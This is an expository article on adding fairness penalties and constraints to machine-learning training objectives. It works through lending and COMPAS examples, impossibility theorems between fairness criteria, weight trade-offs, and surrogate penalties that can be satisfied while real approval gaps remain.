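# What Fair Machine Learning Shows About Adding Ethics Penalties to Training Objectives

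## How an ethical goal is written into a training objective

An ethics penalty is a term that developers add to the quantity a machine-learning model minimises during training, so that a measured ethical failing makes that quantity larger. Researchers in fair machine learning, which studies discrimination by automated decisions, have worked with such terms since about 2012. Most of their experiments involve models that make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, release a defendant or interview a job applicant. Because these decisions are easy to count, researchers can measure fairly exactly what a penalty changes and what it leaves alone. The experiments therefore offer evidence on the larger question of how far penalising bad behaviour can shape what a model values.

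### Models, losses and gradient descent

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple credit model may have twenty parameters, while a large neural network has billions. A lender's model takes in facts about an applicant (income, debts, past repayments) and uses the parameters to combine them into a score between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the chance that the applicant will repay. If the lender turns the score into a decision by approving everyone above some cut-off, the model is a classifier.

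Training means finding good values for the parameters. It requires past cases with known outcomes and a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. In the *Classification* chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the best classifier as the one with the lowest expected loss over a whole population, once someone has assigned a loss to each combination of prediction and true outcome. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For an applicant who repaid, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a score of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. The average loss over all past applicants is the task loss, which training reduces to make the model good at its main job.

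Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce the loss. For each parameter, the computer calculates the slope of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. It then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The procedure requires only a loss whose slope the computer can calculate, not any understanding of loans. This requirement matters a good deal for ethical goals.

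### A lender with two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, where the groups differ in some protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which decisions should not unfairly depend. In group A, 50 applicants would repay. The model approves 40 of them, along with 10 who would not repay. In group B only 20 would repay, and the model approves 16 of them along with 4 who would not. ("Positive" here means approval. In criminal justice a positive prediction usually means high risk, which is bad news for the person concerned, and the switch is a regular source of confusion.)

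| Measure | Group A | Group B | Criterion that asks for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share who would repay | 50 of 100 = 50% | 20 of 100 = 20% | none |
| Approval rate | 50 of 100 = 50% | 20 of 100 = 20% | demographic parity |
| True positive rate: share of repayers approved | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% | equal opportunity |
| False positive rate: share of non-repayers approved | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% | equalized odds, together with the true positive rate |
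| Share of approvals that are correct | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% | predictive parity |

Demographic parity requires each group to receive positive decisions at the same rate, and the lender in the example misses that standard by 30 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to the standard. First, a lender could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Second, the standard rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. In the example, a perfect model would approve only the 50 applicants in one group and the 20 in the other who would repay, so its approval rates would still differ by 30 points.

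Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires the same acceptance rate in each group among people who truly qualify. The lender meets this requirement because a person who would repay has an 80% chance of approval in either group. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. The lender fails this test because an applicant who would default is four times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B.

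Predictive parity considers only the approved applicants and requires positive predictions to be correct equally often in each group. The lender passes at 80%, so the same set of decisions has now passed two tests and failed two. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, discusses this criterion alongside a related one, calibration, which requires any given score to carry the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. She also proves that an imperfect model cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds when base rates differ, so a lender who trains a model to meet one criterion has usually ruled out another. She warns that fairness is a social and ethical concept, which no statistic settles by itself.

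### The penalised loss

To make one of these criteria count during training, developers measure how far the model falls short of it and add the shortfall to the loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × ethics penalty

The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how many units of task loss each unit of the ethical failing counts for in the training objective. At λ = 0, the failing adds nothing to the objective.

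Suppose the lender is choosing between two finished models and, for simplicity, uses the error rate as the task loss and the approval gap as the penalty. The original model makes 28 wrong decisions in 200, an error of 0.14, with a gap of 0.30. An alternative has an error of 0.18 and a gap of 0.10. It might approve 40 people in group A, of whom 35 would repay, and 30 people in group B, of whom 17 would. The totals are then 0.14 + 0.30λ for the original and 0.18 + 0.10λ for the alternative. When λ is 0.1, the original has the lower total, 0.17 against 0.19. When λ is 0.5, the alternative does, 0.23 against 0.29. Both totals equal 0.20 at λ = 0.2, so the original has the lower total below that value and the alternative has the lower total above it.

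Moving to the alternative raises error by 0.04 and reduces the gap by 0.20, so each unit of gap removed adds 0.2 units of error. A lender accepts this trade only if its λ is above 0.2. In this pool of 200 people, the alternative makes eight more wrong decisions. The penalty doesn't account for who is affected by them, or for the other fairness criteria. The alternative approves 70% of the repayers in group A and 85% of those in group B, so it no longer satisfies equal opportunity.

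Gradient descent makes the same trade in small steps, because each update uses the slope of the task loss plus λ times the slope of the penalty. Training settles where these two terms cancel. At that point, reducing the penalty by one more small unit would raise the task loss by λ times that amount. Someone has to choose λ, and so decide how much extra task loss to accept for a given reduction in the penalty.

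However, an approval gap is difficult to train on directly because it is calculated from counts, which change in jumps. A slight change to a parameter usually moves no applicant across the cut-off, so the gap stays the same and its slope is zero, which gives gradient descent no direction for adjusting the parameter. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute that usually moves with the gap, such as the difference between the two groups' average scores. The error rate has the same problem, which is why the task loss is normally a logarithm rather than a count of mistakes.

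Some fairness criteria are harder to enforce with a penalty than others. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) presents a software library that lets developers turn a chosen fairness criterion into a penalty and add it to a neural network's loss. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the paper's penalties reduced unfairness with little loss of predictive performance. But every method tested had trouble achieving predictive parity, and one of the paper's own penalties mostly made both fairness and prediction worse. A likely reason is that predictive parity divides by the number of people approved, which changes with every training step, whereas the true positive rate used for equal opportunity divides by the number who would repay, which training does not change.

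### The first fairness penalties

Deleting the protected attribute from the data rarely works as a substitute for a penalty, because other facts carry the same information. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, give the example of a credit model that uses addresses but not race, in a city where people of one race live in one area. They also measured the effect of deletion when predicting high income from US census records. A standard model predicted high income more often for men than for women, and the gap was 0.189 with the sex column and 0.184 without it.

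Their remedy, the prejudice remover, was among the first fairness penalties. It charges the model for the mutual information between its predictions and the protected attribute, that is, for how much one could learn about a person's sex by looking at the prediction. The charge is zero when the two are statistically independent, which for yes-or-no decisions amounts to demographic parity. As the weight rose, the gap closed and accuracy fell:

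| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 0.851 | 0.189 |
| 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 |
| 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 |
| 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 |

In the bottom row, where the penalty weight was 30, the gap had almost closed, but the model was barely more useful than one that predicts "low income" for everybody. That constant prediction would be right about 76% of the time, because about 30% of the men and 11% of the women in these data had high incomes, and women made up a third of the records. The middle rows are better evidence that a penalty can make a model fairer with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

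Kamishima and colleagues called their fairness term a regularizer, and the name has stuck, but it can mislead because the term differs from ordinary regularization in its inputs and its purpose. Ordinary regularization penalises complexity, typically through the sum of the squared parameters, to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. Their objective contains both kinds of term, with λ weighting complexity and η (eta) weighting unfairness. The complexity penalty depends only on the parameters, whereas the fairness penalty also depends on the data and each person's group, a difference that Bechavod and Ligett (2017) point out for their own penalties in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*. Developers limit complexity in the hope of better predictions on new cases. Buyl and colleagues state that the purpose of a fairness term is to steer training towards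 fair models, whether or not prediction improves.

Bechavod and Ligett wanted equal error rates instead of equal approval rates. In the lending example, their penalty for false positives compares how far, on average, the model places people who would not repay from the cut-off in group A and in group B, and it grows with the difference. A matching penalty for false negatives covers people who would repay. They tested the method on 5,278 records of defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. An ordinary model trained on these records had an accuracy of 0.672, with gaps between black and white defendants of 20 percentage points in false positive rates and 30 in false negative rates. With a squared version of the penalty, the gaps fell to 2 and 3 points and accuracy fell to 0.661. These figures are averages over five random splits of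 the data, measured on defendants not used in training. The gaps are in actual error rates, so on this dataset penalizing differences in average distance evidently reduced differences in error rates too.

Penalties are now a routine tool. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes the prejudice remover as a ready-made component and labels eta the "fairness penalty parameter".

### Constraints and post-processing

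An ethical goal can also be written as a constraint, which the model must meet, rather than a penalty, which can be outweighed by a lower task loss. *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015) uses a constraint. It starts from the "80% rule", a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under which one group's rate of positive decisions should be at least 80% of the other's. For the lender in the example, the ratio is 20 to 50, or 40%. Because the rule has the same flat spots as the approval gap, the paper also uses a stand-in, the covariance between the protected attribute and the applicant's distance from the cut-off. Training then minimises the task loss while keeping this covariance between −c and c, for a threshold c that the developer sets.

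Zafar and colleagues note that fairness constraints can be moved into the objective as regularizers, each with a multiplier. For simple models of the kind they used, each limit c corresponds to some penalty weight λ that gives the same result. A developer using a constraint chooses how much unfairness to allow and learns after training how much accuracy that limit sacrifices, whereas a developer using a penalty chooses how heavily to weigh unfairness against accuracy and learns after training how much unfairness remains. The correspondence is less dependable for neural networks. Buyl and colleagues use a penalty for these because the constrained problem is hard to solve, but the penalized objective matches the constrained one only as λ grows without bound, and only if the penalty is zero for fair models and no others.

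Post-processing leaves training alone and corrects the decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues keep the lender's score as it is and choose a separate cut-off for each group, sometimes making random decisions for people near the cut-off, so that the rates match. This is easy to add to an existing system, but the lender must use each applicant's group when making a decision. Zafar and colleagues avoid this by using the protected attribute only in training. The boundary between the methods is somewhat loose. *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, a textbook chapter on these techniques, also counts direct edits to a trained model's parameters as post-processing.

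### Rewards, and three meanings of "shaping values"

Loan records include a right answer for each person, but many newer systems have no such answers to learn from. A program that plays a game or carries out a task for a user takes a long series of actions, and a language model can answer one question in many acceptable ways. Developers train these systems with a reward, a number that scores an action or an answer, and training adjusts the parameters to make high scores more likely. When developers can't write a formula for a good answer, they often use a reward model. This is a second model, trained on human judgements about which of two answers is better, that predicts the score a person would give. Because training aims for a higher reward, developers subtract an ethics penalty instead of adding it, so the objective becomes the task reward minus λ times the penalty. A reward model is itself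 a stand-in measure, since it approximates what people would approve of and its predictions can be wrong.

With systems like these, people begin to speak of shaping a model's values, and the phrase covers at least three different achievements.

The most modest result is a change in measured behaviour. When the lender penalises the approval gap, the gap shrinks among applicants like those in the training data. Nearly all the results above are of this kind.

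A more ambitious goal is to change behaviour that the penalty doesn't measure. Suppose the same lender opens a branch in another city, starts using the model to set interest rates, or receives applications from a minority that its records never distinguished. The model's fairness may not carry over to these cases. The term "value shaping" is best reserved for changing what a model tends to do across situations, including those the penalty never measured. A smaller approval gap in the old data is weak evidence of such a change.

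The internal basis of a decision is what the model computes to reach its answer. A lender's model might close a gap between racial groups by no longer using addresses as a substitute for race, or by still using them and offsetting their effect.

Kamishima and colleagues tested a fairness penalty on 20,000 made-up records with two features that were equally useful for the prediction. One feature was unrelated to group membership, and the other tended to be higher in one group. Without the penalty, the model gave both features a weight of about 11.3 and made almost no use of group membership itself. Under a heavy penalty, the weight on the neutral feature rose to about 55 and the weight on the group-linked feature fell to about −53. The researchers take the slightly smaller size of the second weight as a sign that the penalty was pushing the model to ignore the group-linked feature. Their figures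 suggest instead that the model was offsetting the difference between the groups, because it had also acquired a constant of −53.6 for one group and +53.6 for the other, which cancel that difference almost exactly. The two groups end up with nearly the same rate of positive decisions, but the model relies on group membership far more than it did without the penalty.

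## Ethical criteria that cannot all be met at once

The lender in the earlier example met equal opportunity and predictive parity, but its false positive rates were 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Even a more careful lender could not have closed that gap without changing the true positive rate or the precision, because these two values and a group's base rate determine its false positive rate exactly.

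### Why equal precision forces unequal error rates

Take one group of N applicants with base rate p, so that Np of them would repay and N(1 − p) would not. If TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the lender approves Np × TPR repayers and N(1 − p) × FPR non-repayers. Precision is the share of approvals that are correct, so wrong approvals stand to right ones as (1 − precision) stands to precision:

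N(1 − p) × FPR = [(1 − precision) / precision] × Np × TPR

Dividing both sides by N(1 − p) gives the identity behind Chouldechova's proof:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

The false positive rate is (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. The last two factors are the same in both groups because the lender has equalised precision and the true positive rate. The first factor, the odds that an applicant would repay, is four times as high in group A, so the false positive rate is too.

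The lender can still choose which equality to give up. It could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but only by cutting the true positive rate there to 20%, which means approving 10 of the 50 repayers. Or it could raise group B's false positive rate to 20%, matching group A's, by approving 16 non-repayers alongside the 16 repayers, but then only half of its approvals in group B would be correct. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may sometimes be the best concession, because the others can reduce the disparity among people with one outcome while increasing it among people with the other. When base rates differ, the identity allows all three equalities only if every approval is correct, because the middle factor is then zero and so are both false positive rates.

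*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about three conditions for scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. Calibration within groups means, for example, that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't. A scoring method can satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

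A little algebra shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of people in the group with the outcome, and y the average score of everyone else in it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x). If x and y are the same in two groups with different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. This is true however the scores were produced, so it also applies to a judge's estimates. The other exception is equal base rates, but meeting all three conditions in that case doesn't guarantee useful scores. One way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which wouldn't help a lender distinguish between applicants.

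### The COMPAS dispute

Both results came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test, and showed that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups.

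Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 of these defendants. Over two years, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. If a score above 4 out of 10 counts as high risk, her regression results imply false positive rates of about 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe was also right about precision, since COMPAS roughly satisfied predictive parity at that cut-off and every higher one.

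The identity shows that much of the disparity follows from the base rates. The odds of reoffending were 1.04 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even with equal precision and true positive rates for both groups, COMPAS would have had a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants, compared with the observed ratio of about 1.9. If COMPAS had equalised the false positive rates while holding precision at 59%, its precision for white defendants, it would have missed around 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

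The disparity could still do harm, even though it has an arithmetical origin. If a high-risk score added a year to a sentence, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about eleven weeks more, on average, than white defendants who would not have. Differences in criminal history do not explain all of the disparity. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, black defendants who did not reoffend still had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk score that white defendants who did not reoffend had.

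Which criterion matters more depends partly on whose perspective is taken. In hiring, *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) argues, an employer who acts on a prediction mostly needs to know how often it is right, whereas unequal error rates can influence who applies for a job and who acquires the skills for it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) sets out an argument for demographic parity, which is that criteria relying on the outcome become less attractive when the outcome is poorly measured. That worry applies to COMPAS, whose records show only the offences that came to light. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, the base rates of 51% and 39% are distorted. Even so, Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for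 predictions of reoffending.

### What training does with two incompatible penalties

A developer who cannot choose between criteria may be tempted to penalise violations of both and let training sort it out. The total loss then has two penalty weights:

total loss = task loss + λ₁ × (gap in false positive rates)² + λ₂ × (gap in precision)²

A simplified version of the loan example fixes group A's decisions, keeps the 16 approved repayers in group B, and leaves out the task loss. Training can then change only how many non-repayers are approved in group B.

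| Ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ | Non-repayers approved in group B | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| only precision penalised | 4 | 15 points | 0 points |
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 14 points | 4 points |
| 4 to 1 | 9 | 9 points | 16 points |
| only false positives penalised | 16 | 0 points | 30 points |

With both penalties in force, the model meets neither criterion, and the ratio of the weights determines how far it misses each. Equal weights don't produce equal gaps, because each extra approval changes precision much more than it changes the false positive rate. If the developer penalises the plain gaps instead of their squares, however, there is no compromise in this example, and training stays at 4 until λ₁ is twice λ₂, then jumps to 16. Every step away from 4 means lending to someone who will default.

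Other pairs of criteria, such as demographic parity and equalized odds, push training towards a useless model. A group with base rate p has an approval rate of p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, or FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their approval rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which means that people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not. A lottery satisfies this condition, and so does rejecting everyone. Rejecting all 200 applicants would be wrong in 70 cases, compared with 28 for the original model. With moderate weights, training stops short of a useless model. But if the developer keeps raising both weights because the gaps remain, a model that treats everyone alike eventually has the lowest total loss.

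Developers would benefit from knowing in advance which compromises are possible. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) derives the Pareto frontier between a decision-maker's gain and a single fairness score, which is the set of models that cannot improve on one without getting worse on the other. But the method cannot handle several fairness scores at once, and equalized odds alone needs two. Developers therefore tend to explore such compromises by training many models with different weights.

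### Experiments that vary the weights

Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, did this with eight fairness measures, each a ratio in which 1 means parity. Their main comparison is between a group measure and an individual one. The group measure divides the average prediction for the disadvantaged group by the average for the other group. The individual measure pairs people from different groups who have similar records and who actually had the outcome, then averages the ratios of their predictions. They trained a small neural network on the COMPAS data and on a US health survey, where the task was to predict who would make ten or more medical visits in a year.

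| Data | Weight on individual / group measure | Individual measure | Group measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7% |
| COMPAS | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3% |
| Health survey | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7% |
| Health survey | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1% |
| Health survey | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4% |

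In the health rows, shifting the weight towards the group measure raised it by 0.03 but lowered the individual measure by 0.15. A committee that chose weights of 0.5 and 0.5 because they sounded even-handed could not have known this beforehand. The COMPAS rows are less trustworthy because an accuracy of 96% is hard to believe on data where Bechavod and Ligett's ordinary model reached 67%. One possible explanation is that an input column reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict.

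In a few cases, including COMPAS, Rahman and colleagues found that when nearly all the weight was already on the group measure, giving it the rest made both measures worse. They leave the reason for future work. The result means that two fairness penalties need not conflict at every weighting, although the impossibility theorems concern different measures.

Group fairness can conflict with individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar predictions, whichever group they belong to. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, reviewed methods that pursue both goals, most commonly by adding one penalty for each. They also argued that the goals conflict. If a model's scores differ between groups, a developer who wants to remove the difference has to adjust the scores according to group membership.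 Some people from different groups who had the same original score will then end up with different scores.

This argument is sound but depends on who counts as similar. If a school decides that a test score of 600 from a badly funded district reflects the same ability as 650 from a rich one, then treating those two applicants alike satisfies individual fairness and also narrows the gap between groups. Some of the researchers covered in Benítez-Peña and colleagues' review go further and attribute the apparent conflict to data shaped by past inequality, or to the way people apply the measures to such data. The review's most practical finding for a developer with two weights to set, though, is that many of the methods let users tune the balance but there is little guidance on how to choose it or reconcile it with legal requirements.

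### How much room approximate fairness leaves

The theorems concern exact equality, and hardly anyone needs false positive rates to match to the last decimal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what becomes possible if the groups may differ by a few percentage points on each measure. For false positives, false negatives and overall accuracy they found a formula. If the base rates differ by 20 points and the tolerance is 5 points, three quarters of all combinations of error rates are permissible. (That includes plenty of bad models, since a coin flip has equal error rates too.)

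When the researchers replaced accuracy with precision, they had to count solutions by computer, on a grid with steps of one percentage point. They found 3,640 solutions with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, there were still many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. They note that differences of 10 to 15 points are common in practice.

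COMPAS falls within that range. Its white defendants had a precision of 59% and a false positive rate of 23%, which by the identity gives a true positive rate of about 53%. A tool with a precision of 64%, a false positive rate of 28% and a true positive rate of 48% for black defendants would be consistent with their base rate and within 5 points of the white defendants' figures on every measure. The loan example is harder because its base rates differ by 30 points. With precision and true positive rates around 80%, the lender could let both measures differ between the groups by the full tolerance and still have false positive rates of roughly 16% and 6%. It would need a considerably better model to meet the tolerance. At a precision of 95%, the false positive rates would be about 4% and 1%.

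This is consistent with the work of Kleinberg and colleagues, who also proved an approximate version of their theorem. Under that version, as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the situation must approach perfect prediction or equal base rates. Bell and colleagues show that at tolerances people might accept, the situation can still be fairly far from both.

For 16 prediction tasks based on real data, the researchers searched for a set of people whose selection would satisfy all three criteria, and they often found one. For predicting employment in New York, selections of every size worked, whether the researchers compared men with women or compared racial groups. For a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rates were 27% in rural areas and 9% in cities, no size worked. These experiments offer limited support because the search used the true outcomes, which a lender doesn't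 have when an application arrives. Where it succeeded, the search showed that a fair selection existed among those people, but not that a model could find it from the information available, let alone that gradient descent on a penalised loss would.

### Whether parity is the right target

A more radical reply is that the conflict hardly matters because the criteria are poor goals. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use diabetes screening as an example. The disease affects about 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. Suppose a blood test is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Applying that cut-off to everyone means screening 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, which violates demographic parity. A health service could achieve parity by screening 75% of each group, with cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian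 Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a test they ought to have, some white Americans would take one they don't need, and nobody would be better off.

Error rates and approval rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, but the decision is only in doubt for people close to it. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, applying the same cut-off to both produces different rates. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the policy with the best results for the people concerned violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates.

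Requiring equal false positive rates can also favor less accurate risk estimates. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* deliberately blurs the estimates for black defendants in the Broward County data by giving low-risk and high-risk people the same averaged score. The false positive rate for black defendants falls to the rate for white defendants once the estimates are barely better than guessing. At that point, which black defendants are detained depends mostly on chance rather than risk.

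The argument is strongest where its assumptions hold. They fit screening well because the patient bears the burdens and gets the benefits, and a blood test settles who has the disease. They fit bail less well because detention burdens one person for the safety of others, and the risk estimates come from arrest records that may reflect where the police looked. The paper acknowledges that different cut-offs can be justified if, for example, detention does more damage in one community than in another. Dropping parity also doesn't remove the need to choose weights. In the paper's other main example, a college wants students who are both well prepared and diverse, and someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. But the college is now weighing a result it cares about instead of a ratio between groups.

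*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) argues that even the criteria that use outcomes account for very little from the standpoint of consequentialism, which is roughly the view that only outcomes matter morally. They leave out effects on the families and neighbours of the people being judged, as well as the later consequences of the decision. In the loan example, each criterion uses at most two facts about an applicant besides group membership: whether the lender approved the loan, and whether the applicant would repay it. One loan might start a business that employs many neighbours and another might lead to bankruptcy, but a penalty on approval rates would count the two as equal.

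Card and Smith acknowledge that consequentialism doesn't supply a better formula. Long-term effects are hard to predict, and people disagree about how to value them, so choosing the values is political. A lender who took their advice would want to penalise financial ruin that came years after the loan, but would have to train the model long before then.

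## Penalties that read as satisfied while the unfairness remains

A lender who has settled on a single fairness criterion, and can measure it today, still has to check that the penalty tracks it. Training can reduce the penalty to zero while the model treats the two groups as differently as before. Sometimes this happens because the penalty uses a stand-in measure, which can differ from the real gap. In other cases the measure is sound, but the model has memorised its training data and makes no mistakes there for the penalty to compare.

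### Equal averages, unequal decisions

The simplest smooth stand-in for the approval gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, where a positive score means approval and a negative score means rejection. This linear penalty underlies the constraint of Zafar and colleagues, which limits a covariance that is a fixed multiple of the difference. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg showed in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020) that a model can bring the difference to zero and still be very unfair.

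Five applicants from each group are enough to see how:

| Model | Scores in group A | Scores in group B | Average scores | Approved in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 | 1, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 1.8 and −1.8 | 4 and 1 |
| Two scores changed | 4, 3, 2, 1, −10 | 10, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| Then 2.5 added to all | 6.5, 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, −7.5 | 12.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 4 and 3 |
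| Or 5 added to all | 9, 8, 7, 6, −5 | 15, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 5 |

The ordinary model has a penalty of 3.6 and an approval gap of 60 percentage points. The model gets from the first row to the second by lowering the score of the one rejected applicant in group A and raising the score of the one approved applicant in group B. The two groups' average scores are now equal and the penalty is zero, but every applicant gets the same decision as before. If those two decisions were right, the change also slightly reduces a logarithmic task loss, which falls when a correct score becomes more extreme.

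The last two rows add the same amount to every score, as happens when training changes the model's intercept, the constant b in the score g(x) + b. Because b appears in both groups' averages, it cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The decisions still depend on b. Between the second row and the last, the gap goes from 60 points in favour of group A to 20 points in favour of group B, while the penalty stays at zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the intercept also has no effect on Zafar and colleagues' constraint or on a close relative of it. During training, then, the task loss alone determines the intercept.

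Changing two scores and leaving the other eight alone requires a flexible model. A model with few parameters can't change one applicant's score without also changing the scores of similar applicants. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 records from the Adult dataset, which contains US census data used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They varied the fairness limit on the linear stand-in and the strength of ordinary regularization. When regularization was weak, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the real gap. It reduced the gap only when regularization was strong enough to keep the model simple, so fairness depended mostly on a setting meant to control complexity.

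This may explain why penalising average distances worked so well for Bechavod and Ligett on the COMPAS records. Their classifier was a simple one.

A larger comparison covered six datasets, with each constraint set to require perfect fairness. On Adult and a Dutch dataset, the linear stand-ins gave reasonable gaps with a simple model but much worse ones with a flexible model. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they produced little or no improvement with either model. On Adult, every method that reached demographic parity ended up close to a constant classifier, which is useless because it gives everyone the same answer. Kamishima and colleagues' heaviest penalty had also approached this result.

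Curved stand-ins follow the real gap more closely than the linear one, but they have other problems. Zafar and colleagues later proposed one that is hard to optimise, and training may settle on a poor solution. Another method, by Wu and colleagues, places an upper and a lower bound on the gap, both easy to optimise. On a small artificial dataset that Lohaus and colleagues used as an illustration, no model could satisfy both bounds when the permitted gap was 1.13 or less. An approval gap can never exceed 1, so any limit the method could meet on that dataset would have allowed every possible gap.

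### Stand-ins that lead to the right classifier

Lohaus and colleagues propose a remedy called SearchFair, which trains models with the stand-in but uses the real gap to choose the penalty's weight, λ. It drops the absolute value from the penalty, so that the term goes on favouring the disadvantaged group even after the groups' scores match. At λ = 0 the model favours one group, and at a high enough λ it favours the other. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the real gap changes continuously in between, so it must be zero at some value of λ. SearchFair looks for that value by repeated halving. It trains a model at the midpoint of the range, measures the gap in the model's actual decisions, keeps the half in which the gap changes sign, and repeats this ten times.

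In the experiments, SearchFair always brought the fairness gap very close to zero, and only one other method, which doesn't rely on a convex surrogate, matched it. Closing the gap reduced accuracy slightly on the Dutch data and CelebA. However, SearchFair guarantees fairness but not usefulness, and on Adult it ended up close to the constant classifier, as the other methods did.

A stand-in can be useful without equaling the approval gap, as long as the model with the lowest substitute loss makes the same decisions as the model with the lowest true loss, which combines the error rate and the approval gap at the chosen λ. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows when this holds for demographic parity and equal opportunity. For the convex losses it considers, the answer depends only on slopes at the cut-off. One condition for demographic parity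 is that the task loss's slopes for the two outcomes differ by as much as the stand-in's slopes for the two groups. The logarithmic loss has a slope of −½ for people who would repay and +½ for people who would not, a difference of −1. The linear stand-in also has a difference of −1 and meets the other conditions, so it can still lead to the right classifier, even though it failed badly in the example above.

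It does so only while λ stays below a limit. Let r be an applicant's chance of repaying, q the chance that the applicant belongs to group A judging by the application, and a the share of group A among all applicants. If group A is the favoured group, the combined loss is lowest for this applicant when the model's predicted probability equals

S = r − λ(q − a)

The model then approves everyone whose S is above 0.5, which is the rule that minimises the true loss. But suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of belonging to group A, which makes up half the pool. Then S = 0.1 − 0.4λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.25. Above that, S is negative and no probability can equal it, so the loss keeps falling as the score goes to minus infinity, and training has no solution. One unusual type of applicant can set the limit, which is why Song and colleagues can't name a λ that is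 safe for every dataset. In their simulation, the excess loss stayed small below a limit of about 1.18 and rose steeply above it.

The result assumes unlimited data, so it is compatible with the failures that Lohaus and colleagues found. With unlimited data, some applicants who look alike repay and others don't, so an extreme score produces a large loss on those it gets wrong. In a finite training set, a flexible model can avoid that loss by fitting an extreme score to one applicant's recorded outcome. The theory also defines the "right" classifier as the best one at the chosen λ, and that classifier may still have a sizeable gap.

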